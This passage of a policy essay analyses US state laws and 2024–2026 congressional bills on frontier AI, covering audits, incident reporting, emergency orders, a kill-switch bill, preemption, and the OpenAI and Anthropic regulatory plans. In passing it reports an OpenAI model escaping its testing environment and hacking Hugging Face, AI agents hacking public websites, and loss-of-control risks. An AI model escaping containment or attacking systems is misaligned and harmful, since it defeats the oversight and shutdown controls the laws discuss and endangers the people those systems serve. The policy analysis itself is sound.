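After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, with Li as one of its three leaders, for the empirical analysis he had found missing. The group's 2025 report stressed transparency, incident reporting and outside scrutiny, and Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 along similar lines. His office describes the bill as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, but it does not restrict releases.

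Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent annual audits of large frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits start in 2028, which leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including following its own framework.

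Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from disclosure toward verification. But the auditor verifies the company's conduct, not whether its tests predict a catastrophe.

All three laws consist mostly of duties that an official can check without a valid test of danger. That made them easier to defend against Lofgren's objection and easier for companies to accept, since the largest ones were already doing much of what the laws require. The second reason, a political one, probably mattered more in New York, where the governor started from California's text. But the two reasons are connected, because the companies' lobbyists could call the ban vague only while nobody had a good way to measure the risk.

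### How a court would judge an unreasonable risk

Vagueness alone is a weak objection, because courts apply vague standards all the time. Negligence law requires drivers, doctors and manufacturers to take reasonable care, and no statute lists everything this involves. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula. Someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

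*B < P·L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm, and *L* is the size of the harm. When a precaution only reduces the probability, *P* is the reduction.

Suppose a dangerous model would cause the hypothetical loss of 1000 used earlier, and a filter against questions about pathogens would halve the risk at a cost of 0.1. Omitting the filter is unreasonable if the chance of danger is above 0.02 percent, whereas holding the whole model back, at a cost of 5, makes sense only above about 0.5 percent. A court can therefore be very unsure of the probability and still conclude that the company should have installed the filter. A duty to take low-cost precautions can work with much weaker evidence of danger than a release ban, which needs the strongest evidence because holding a model back is usually the most expensive precaution available.

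Under SB 1047, a court could have judged whether a company took reasonable care without measuring the danger itself. It would have considered the quality of the company's protocol, whether the company followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks.

Comparison with similar developers is a poor test of care if they are all careless, but under negligence law a court can find that a whole industry's practice falls short. In 1928 two barges sank in a storm off New Jersey after the tugs towing them, which had no working radios, missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but in 1932 Hand's court held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available device. SB 1047 likewise made the comparison with other developers relevant but not conclusive.

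The negligence analogy is weaker before any harm has occurred, which is when a release ban matters most. Negligence cases usually follow an accident, so the court can see what went wrong and ask which precaution would have prevented it. To stop a release, the attorney general would have to prove the risk beforehand. Given the results of the 40-volunteer trial, a judge who asked whether the model probably exceeded the limit would allow the release, but one who asked whether a 35 percent chance of exceeding it was an unreasonable risk might well forbid it. Neither bill specified which question judges should ask, and that choice would decide most cases with inconclusive tests.

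The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 suggests that judges may demand a lot from regulators. It let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome options. An attorney general relying on one small trial would have a far weaker case than the agency did, because asbestos had already killed many thousands of people.

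New York's original text counted harm done by a person using the model only if that person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A terrorist attack with a 1 percent chance is foreseeable but not probable. Read literally, the clause would have excluded many of the rare disasters that the ban was supposed to prevent.

Courts have sometimes avoided deciding what care is reasonable for new and poorly understood technologies. In the 1920s, many American states made aircraft owners pay for damage on the ground even if they had been careful. As flying became safer and more familiar, most states moved to ordinary negligence. A state could apply the earlier rule to frontier AI, which would spare judges from deciding what care was reasonable but would not stop a release beforehand.

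A ban on unreasonable risk would work best in the case Bores described, in which a company's own tests reveal a serious danger and it releases the model without adequate safeguards, because the company's records would be strong evidence against it. But the ban would also give companies a reason to avoid tests that might have embarrassing results, so it would need to come with a duty to test and keep records, as it did in both bills.

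Senator Scott Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the lawmakers behind the three state laws, now want more than disclosure. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, they ask the leading companies to agree on an independently verified limit to the pace of development. They note that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the first model to reach the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. If the original RAISE Act had been in force, New York's attorney general could have asked a court to block such a release. OpenAI's classification would have been strong evidence of the capability, and the judge would have had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. Under the act that takes effect in January, the judge could consider only whether the company had kept its own promises and told the truth about them.

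## Bills in Congress, 2024 to 2026

While California and New York were giving up their release bans, members of Congress wrote several bills that would give the federal government a role in frontier AI releases. None had become law by early December 2026. The bill that most resembles a licensing system would require developers to take part in government tests but not to pass them. The most detailed bill would let a developer release a model unless an official intervened.

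In December 2024, a bipartisan group of senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the largest models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework included licensing, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025) on September 29, 2025. It would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, so the bill would not cover them. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint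 resolution approving it.

The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program. Its staff would run standardized, classified tests and collect data on how likely each system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The staff would have to attack a system's safeguards at least as skillfully as they expect real attackers to. Independent assessors would also test the systems where feasible. The developer would then get a formal report on the risks.

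Every developer of a covered system would have to participate, starting when it takes steps toward a training run. On request, it would have to hand over the system's code, training data, weights and details of how it was trained. With the weights, testers could retrain a model to remove its refusals and see what a thief could do with it. But the government's copies of the weights could also be stolen, and the bill sets no security standard for them.

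No one could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. "Deploy" means giving anyone outside the developer's custody access to the system, including by publishing the weights, so the ban would not cover a company's own use of a model. The duty to hand over materials would apply before deployment, so the department could still examine a model that only employees use. Violations would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

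S. 2938 requires developers to take part in the Energy Department's testing, but it doesn't require their models to pass. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical company from the earlier example, trains its next model with 2 × 10^26 operations and gives the department everything it requests. The testers report that the model substantially helps novices make a biological weapon. The bill would not stop Alder from releasing the model the next day. If the model instead did well on every test but Alder withheld its training data, the release would be illegal.

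Officials might still be able to use the bill to delay a release, because it doesn't define participation and sets no deadline for the tests or procedure for appeals. If the department counted developers as participating only once testing was complete, a slow test would work like a refusal. Read literally, the bill could block every new release between its enactment and the start of the program, because developers couldn't participate yet. A court would probably avoid that reading, but Congress could rule it out by adding one sentence.

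The blog Chemical Facility Security News notes in its *Review* (2025) of the bill that the Energy Department would get no power to regulate developers. But it calls the duty to provide information, backed by penalties, a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to grow into an active one. That outcome is at least partly intended, since the department would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, including standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test data. It would also have to propose ways to monitor computing hardware and options for managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalization. The department would update these proposals every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

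This order of events is a reasonable answer to critics who say the tests aren't ready, because the government would learn what its tests can show before deciding whether to make approval depend on them. Government testers would also do much of the investigating, which gets around the problem that companies investigate less when nobody can refuse them permission.

However, the data could be hard to use because the bill defines adverse incidents loosely. They include any "loss-of-control scenario", which covers an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asks for 200 fits that description. Under a literal reading, every model would have a high probability of an adverse incident, and the department would have to find its own way to separate trivial incidents from dangerous ones.

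The greater weakness is that even if a test showed officials that a model was dangerous, the bill would give them no power to stop its release. The report would at least put the company on notice, and someone injured later might use it in court as evidence of carelessness, although it would be classified and they might not be able to obtain it.

In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they cited recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly about existential risk the week before. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, and President Trump called the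 idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, on June 4, 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework with the thresholds they use to decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also give CAISI a basis in law (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Later that month, the House Science Committee approved a separate bill that would do the same (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

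The part of the draft on frontier models became a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, dated July 23. The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it places more duties on bigger companies.

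| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report with each release, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, get a yearly compliance audit, and report every three months on risks from internal use |
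| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed auditor to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

This is stricter than the state laws in some respects. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident even if nobody has been hurt yet, which is not the case under New York's RAISE Act. The licensed auditors would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, whereas auditors in Illinois mainly check whether the company has done what it promised.

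The revenue test leaves a gap because a company must exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds to count as large. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the spending test as a way to catch companies with modest revenue and enormous budgets, and expresses hope that it will reveal what Ilya Sutskever's secretive company, Safe Superintelligence, has been doing. But a company that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. If it used its model only internally, it would have to report critical incidents but would not need a safety framework or an audit.

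Under the bill, officials also couldn't adjust for more efficient training, because they could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. They would have to review the threshold at least every two years and consider improvements in algorithms, but those improvements are a reason to lower it.

### What the auditors would have to find

The licensed auditors would look for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

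This is the cost-benefit comparison from the earlier calculations. If a dangerous model causes a loss of 1000 and a safe one brings a benefit of 5, a model is acceptable when its chance of being dangerous is below about 0.5 percent. If the benefit is 50, the limit rises to almost 5 percent. The more useful model can be about ten times as likely to be dangerous and still be acceptable, which makes economic sense but may surprise anyone who expects a fixed safety standard. An auditor would have to know whether a model's risk is below the limit, and no available test can measure such a small probability.

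The bill lets auditors choose the tests. To get a license, an auditor would submit a plan with its benchmarks and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the auditor assesses reach the acceptable level. If the Under Secretary applied this requirement strictly, no auditor could get a license until better tests existed.

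Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would not have to hire an auditor until a year after the first suitable one was licensed. If no auditor qualified, the requirement would never take effect, so the Under Secretary would be under pressure to accept imperfect methods. When a drug law demands proof that nobody can give, by contrast, the drug stays off the market. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and officials kept to its schedule, the deadline for hiring an auditor would probably not arrive before mid-2028.

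Auditors also couldn't block a release. They would report at least every six months, regardless of when new models come out, although the Under Secretary could order extra assessments. A company that received recommendations would have 14 days to tell the auditor how it had responded or planned to respond. The bill contains no penalty for simply rejecting the recommendations, though later regulations might require corrective action in some cases. If an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

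### Emergency orders

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, even if it was already on the market. The developer still wouldn't need approval in advance.

The order would require an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk need only be "foreseeable and material", so the disaster itself doesn't have to be close or likely. In the trial with 40 volunteers, a 35 percent chance that the model exceeded the limit could easily count as a material risk. Before the Secretary made a final finding, officials would have to apply any test methods the Secretary had published. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, and if there were none, officials could proceed without them.

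The procedure is much more precise than the criterion. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the company a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the company receives the order on day 0 and applies for a hearing the next day, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order lapses a week later unless a final order has replaced it. Without a hearing, it lapses on day 45. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding. One provisional order and one final order could together keep a model off the market for about four and a half months, a large part of many models' commercial life.

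At the hearing, the government would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't explain how much evidence is adequate. The Secretary would choose the hearing officer. Until a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. After that, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. The advocacy group ARI has called for clear standards and a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for stopping a deployment. The FRONTIER Act provides most of that procedure but leaves the standards vague.

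Its most important protection for developers may be that these orders would be the only legal way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other such restriction would be unenforceable. This clearly responds to the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. An administration could still give a different reason for a restriction, and a court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the motive.

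### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a "kill switch" bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, soon after an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. A company could owe up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million for ignoring an order.

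Companies could be required to build the switch without a valid test of danger, because an inspector can check it by timing a shutdown drill. Someone would still have to judge when to order its use. The bill leaves it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the same department, to decide which companies, models and incidents the law would cover. Officials would probably have better evidence by then than at release, because a loss of control may leave visible traces, but a shutdown can't undo harm already done.

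### The Senate talks and Warner's bill

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would combine a general duty with a power to block. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the version Reuters described in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could request proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

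As with the state bills, the duty of care could work with much weaker evidence than the power to block. Rozen reported that federal courts would be involved if the government wanted to block a model, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a company challenging the decision in court. Who has to go to court first matters a great deal. If officials need a judge's order to block a model, inconclusive evidence leads to its release, but if the company has to sue, the model stays blocked while the judge decides.

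The senators had not settled how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce anything before the election.

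That same day, Cruz blocked another bill, the AI Risk Management and Security Act. Its sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, wanted the government to have access to models 45 days before their release. Evaluators could do a lot of automated testing in that time, though they might struggle to recruit 730 volunteers for a laboratory trial. Early access also raises the question of discretion again, because somebody must decide whether the release goes ahead if officials find something worrying on day 40. An independent judge can restrain the officials only if the law specifies what they must show.

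### Who would write the test criteria

The table compares the bills by the parts that a licensing gate needs.

| Proposal | Trigger | Evidence required | Who decides | Default if no decision | Appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 operations | Participation and requested materials | Energy Department tests but doesn't approve | Release, if the developer has complied | None in the bill | Introduced September 2025 |
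| Great American AI Act draft | Heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety framework | Developer, using its own thresholds | Release | No refusal to appeal | Replaced in part by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | For an emergency order, a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Release, and orders lapse | Department hearing, then federal court | Introduced July 2026 |
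| AI Kill Switch Act | Set by agency rules | Emergency such as loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | Model keeps running | None mentioned by Roll Call | Introduced July 2026 |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Most advanced capabilities | Proof of reasonable steps, on request | Government, with powers undecided | Undecided | Federal court | No text published, and talks stalled |

Neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act writes a test with a pass mark into law. The FRONTIER Act comes closest because it defines catastrophic harm in deaths and dollars and tells auditors to weigh risks against benefits, but it leaves the tests to the auditors and the Commerce Department. S. 2938 has the Energy Department design the tests and recommend standards later. The Kill Switch Act lets an agency decide what it covers, and the Great American AI Act draft relies on each developer's own thresholds.

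Letting an agency set the tests is sensible when tests improve every few months. The drug law of 1938 did much the same, but it required companies to submit adequate tests before they could sell a drug. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials must instead gather enough evidence to stop a model, and they have been given no standard for how much is enough.

### The dispute over state law

Both House proposals would override state laws, and this caused more open conflict than the safety rules did. The Great American AI Act draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. The draft did not distinguish this from ordinary preemption, in which federal law displaces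 state law.

Obernolte wants uniform national rules so that developers don't face different rules from state to state. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that states have already tried several approaches, and that only the modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law. Congress could use those laws as a model. Preparing three sets of similar reports is also mostly a waste of a safety team's time.

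Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but judged that its broad preemption made it harmful on balance. The objection is especially strong while the tests are immature. If Congress chooses the wrong approach, a state could demonstrate a better one, provided that federal law allows the state to try it.

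The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI auditing organization AVERI, praised the narrower override and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. But the override no longer expires after three years, and it covers most of what the three state laws do. It would also stop states from requiring outside approval before release, so California couldn't require a license based on catastrophic risk even if scientists developed a valid test.

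A release ban like the one New York dropped might survive preemption, because it is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting rule. States could still apply general laws such as negligence, regulate how people use AI and protect children. The Senate draft would also override state laws, so this dispute would have arisen whichever bill moved first.

### After the November elections

Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027. The pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Londoño (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a new AI law would also have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require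 many Republican votes.

Londoño sees the threat of a Trump veto as an opportunity for light regulation. The threat does give disclosure and audits an advantage over a power to refuse releases, particularly as the administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements, such as its June executive order and the September accord with AI companies. But public opinion may matter too. In a poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI. That shows strong support for some kind of action, though "guardrails" could mean anything from a published report to a ban.

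In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She would normally be in line to chair the committee under the new majority, so her plan could become more important than the draft Cruz was negotiating. Moran and two Democrats are also starting a House caucus on AI safety.

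Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee modeled on the one that oversaw nuclear power from 1946. Such a committee could build expertise that most members of Congress lack. But the original committee had trouble getting facts from the agency it supervised, which tried to hide failed tests of emergency cooling. A new committee would need a legal right to see the results of AI safety tests.

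## What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June 2026

While Congress argued over these bills, it could draw on two detailed industry plans, OpenAI's blueprint of June 2, 2026, and Anthropic's framework of June 10. Both companies want outsiders to examine the most capable models. If a model does badly in that examination, OpenAI would still let the developer release it, whereas Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving the government power to "block or deter" dangerous releases.

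### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would examine a model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk, then recommend improvements. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. Federal agencies could not use frontier models that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation, which would give companies that want government contracts a reason to take part. But like S. 2938, the blueprint would require a model only to undergo the evaluation, not to do well on it.

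OpenAI doesn't want a "single institutional gatekeeper", and it wants to keep releasing models in small steps and learning from their use. This is partly reasonable given the state of the tests. But the blueprint would deny CAISI a veto even when a model clearly failed, and the developer could ignore the result.

The duty to undergo evaluation would begin only once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". The blueprint doesn't specify who would decide whether CAISI had met that condition. Congress could therefore enact the requirement years before developers had to comply.

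### Khan's critique of the blueprint

This delay is central to Khan's review. She describes the blueprint's apparent list of duties as a sequence of steps. The evaluations can't begin until the missing test methods exist, and the outside assessments must wait for CAISI to write standards and certify the assessors. Khan expects this to take years.

Preemption, by contrast, could take effect on the day the law passed. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, and argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. Khan warns of a gap in which California's SB 53 no longer applies and its federal replacement doesn't work yet. She notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies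 must report.

Khan suggests two changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, it could get a limited extension, rather than the developer automatically getting permission. The government could also assess the companies itself. Private assessors are useful when officials have too many products to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Both suggestions look sensible, but they would require a much stronger CAISI, and an extension would only postpone the problem if CAISI stayed short of staff.

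### CAISI's staff, budget and record

Despite its small size, CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so evaluators could see what a model could do when it didn't refuse. But the number of evaluations doesn't show how thorough they were. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities that the UK's AISI had found and none that CAISI had found.

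The center had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The think tank IFP estimates that the center needs $26 million a year for basic work and $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned it. stephenvantran (2026), a blogger citing Federal News Network, puts the center's staff at roughly 30. At IFP's assumed full cost of about $350,000 per technical employee, the whole $15 million would pay for about 43 of them, with nothing left for computing power or outside experts. According to Transformer, AISI has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff.

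CAISI may get more money, but probably not as much as IFP recommends. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. The bill that the House Science Committee approved would authorize $20 million. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, FedScoop reported.

The US center for AI safety has problems besides money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the center, now renamed CAISI by the administration, had no permanent director in November and had stopped publishing its research. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House also planned to put three of CAISI's senior officials under its own supervision. Some observers hope this will bring the center influence and funding, while others fear that politicians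 will soften its findings. Either way, the situation is a problem for OpenAI's blueprint, which relies heavily on public disclosure. If CAISI can't publish its own report, outsiders have only the developer's account of what the evaluators found.

The methods aren't finished either. In late November, NIST asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, or how much a model improves what its users can do (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The trial with 40 volunteers is an uplift test.

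### Amodei's case for going beyond disclosure

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains the reasoning behind the company's plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He argues that a strict law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws, which would produce evidence for better laws later.

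He thinks that stage ended in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, so he now wants FAA-style rules. He says even stricter rules may be needed, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials".

Mythos Preview is good evidence that models can now be dangerous in cybersecurity, but much weaker evidence that anyone can test for the other risks Amodei wants to cover. In 2024 he worried about laws that came before the tests, and that worry still applies to loss of control and automated AI research.

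### Anthropic's framework step by step

The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending threshold would capture companies with huge budgets and no sales, which the FRONTIER Act misses. Anthropic accepts that training dangerous models may get cheaper and that a capability threshold may then make sense. But officials would then need a valid test even to decide which developers the law covered.

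If Alder, the hypothetical company, trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $600 million a year from AI, it would have to test the model for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would also have to publish a safety framework, a report with each major release, and a broader risk report at least every six months. A reader of the public version of the risk report should be able to reach about the same conclusion as someone who has seen all of Alder's evidence. This demanding standard would make excessive redaction harder to defend.

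Alder must also hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator sees the unredacted reports, gets access to Alder's most capable models and publishes a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign good ones in important cases. That would be a change, because AI safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

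A government agency could then act if it found one of four violations.

| Violation | What officials would check | Is a valid test needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Required reports or evaluations are missing | Whether the documents exist | No |
| The evaluator was not independent or qualified | Financial ties and credentials | Not for independence, but partly for qualifications |
| The evaluator had too little time or access | Contracts, logs and the evaluator's account | Partly, because the time needed depends on the test |
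| The developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards | What the reports conclude | Not to read the conclusion, but to reach it |

Officials could enforce most of this today. Only the fourth violation directly addresses dangerous models, and for that one Anthropic has shifted the problem of finding valid tests from the agency to the evaluator. An official would only have to read that a model poses a significant risk, but someone would still have to determine whether it does. Alder would also have a strong reason never to call a risk "significant" in its own report.

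The agency could seek fines, a ban on Alder's further models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Alder would not need a license or other approval before releasing a model. This makes the framework milder than Amodei's comparison to the FAA suggests, because the FAA certifies aircraft in advance. If Alder released a dangerous model between two reviews, the agency would probably act only afterwards, which would be too late if Alder had published the weights.

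Anthropic also suggests ways to prevent the agency from abusing its power. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, though it could get temporary measures against an imminent catastrophe. It could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could get a fast court hearing. None of these protections existed two days later, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

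The rule against the agency's own risk assessments is a good answer to the worry that officials would use safety as an excuse to punish a company they disliked. Its serious drawback is that the agency could not act if intelligence officers learned that terrorists were using Alder's model but the evaluator had found nothing wrong. Anthropic also wants a government body to be able to do the evaluations eventually. If the agency that enforced the law also did the evaluations, its own finding could count as the fourth violation, and the rule would no longer restrain it much.

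Legislators can choose which of these protections and penalties to combine, and Anthropic says they could start with a lighter version. A legislature could adopt the reports and fines without any power to stop a release, and still claim to have followed the framework.

### One inconclusive trial under both plans

Neither plan limits how much a model may help novices, so suppose that Congress has added a limit and that CAISI is ready to evaluate models. Suppose also that the trial with 40 volunteers again leaves a 35 percent chance that Alder's model exceeds that limit.

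| What happens | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator reports that the result is inconclusive | Release | Release |
| The evaluator misses its deadline | Release | Release, but the agency may seek a ban on Alder's next model |
| The evaluator had no time for a larger trial | Release | Release, but the agency may seek a ban on Alder's next model |
| The evaluator calls a 35 percent chance a significant risk | Release, with the finding published | The agency may seek a fine, a ban on further models or, in extreme cases, restrictions |

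Under both plans, an ordinary inconclusive result leads to release, so neither plan is precautionary in that case. Under Anthropic's framework, a lot would depend on the evaluator's wording. The agency could go to court if the evaluator wrote that a 35 percent chance was itself a significant risk, but it would have no case if the evaluator had the same data and wrote that it "could not establish a significant risk".

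The difference in the third row may be the most useful. An evaluator could complain that it had no time to run the trial with about 730 volunteers that might settle the question, and the agency could try to hold back Alder's next model until someone had run that trial. Alder would then have a reason to pay for better evidence, although the doubtful model would already be on the market.

### Whether the rules would protect the incumbents

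Both companies would be writing rules for their future competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Connor Leahy of ControlAI objects to the companies having any role in regulation, and compares them to players who want to referee their own match. "Regulation should never come from industry," he said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

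Khan makes a more specific version of the objection. She compares the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it joins the frontier. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay 2 percent of it, and one with $50 billion would pay 0.02 percent. OpenAI promises not to lock "today's industry structure into law", but Khan points out that it specifies neither the threshold nor who pays.

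Anthropic's framework addresses this better, because it exempts companies below both the revenue and the spending thresholds and suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators. But Adam Gleave, who runs the research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market", and that model might come from an exempt company.

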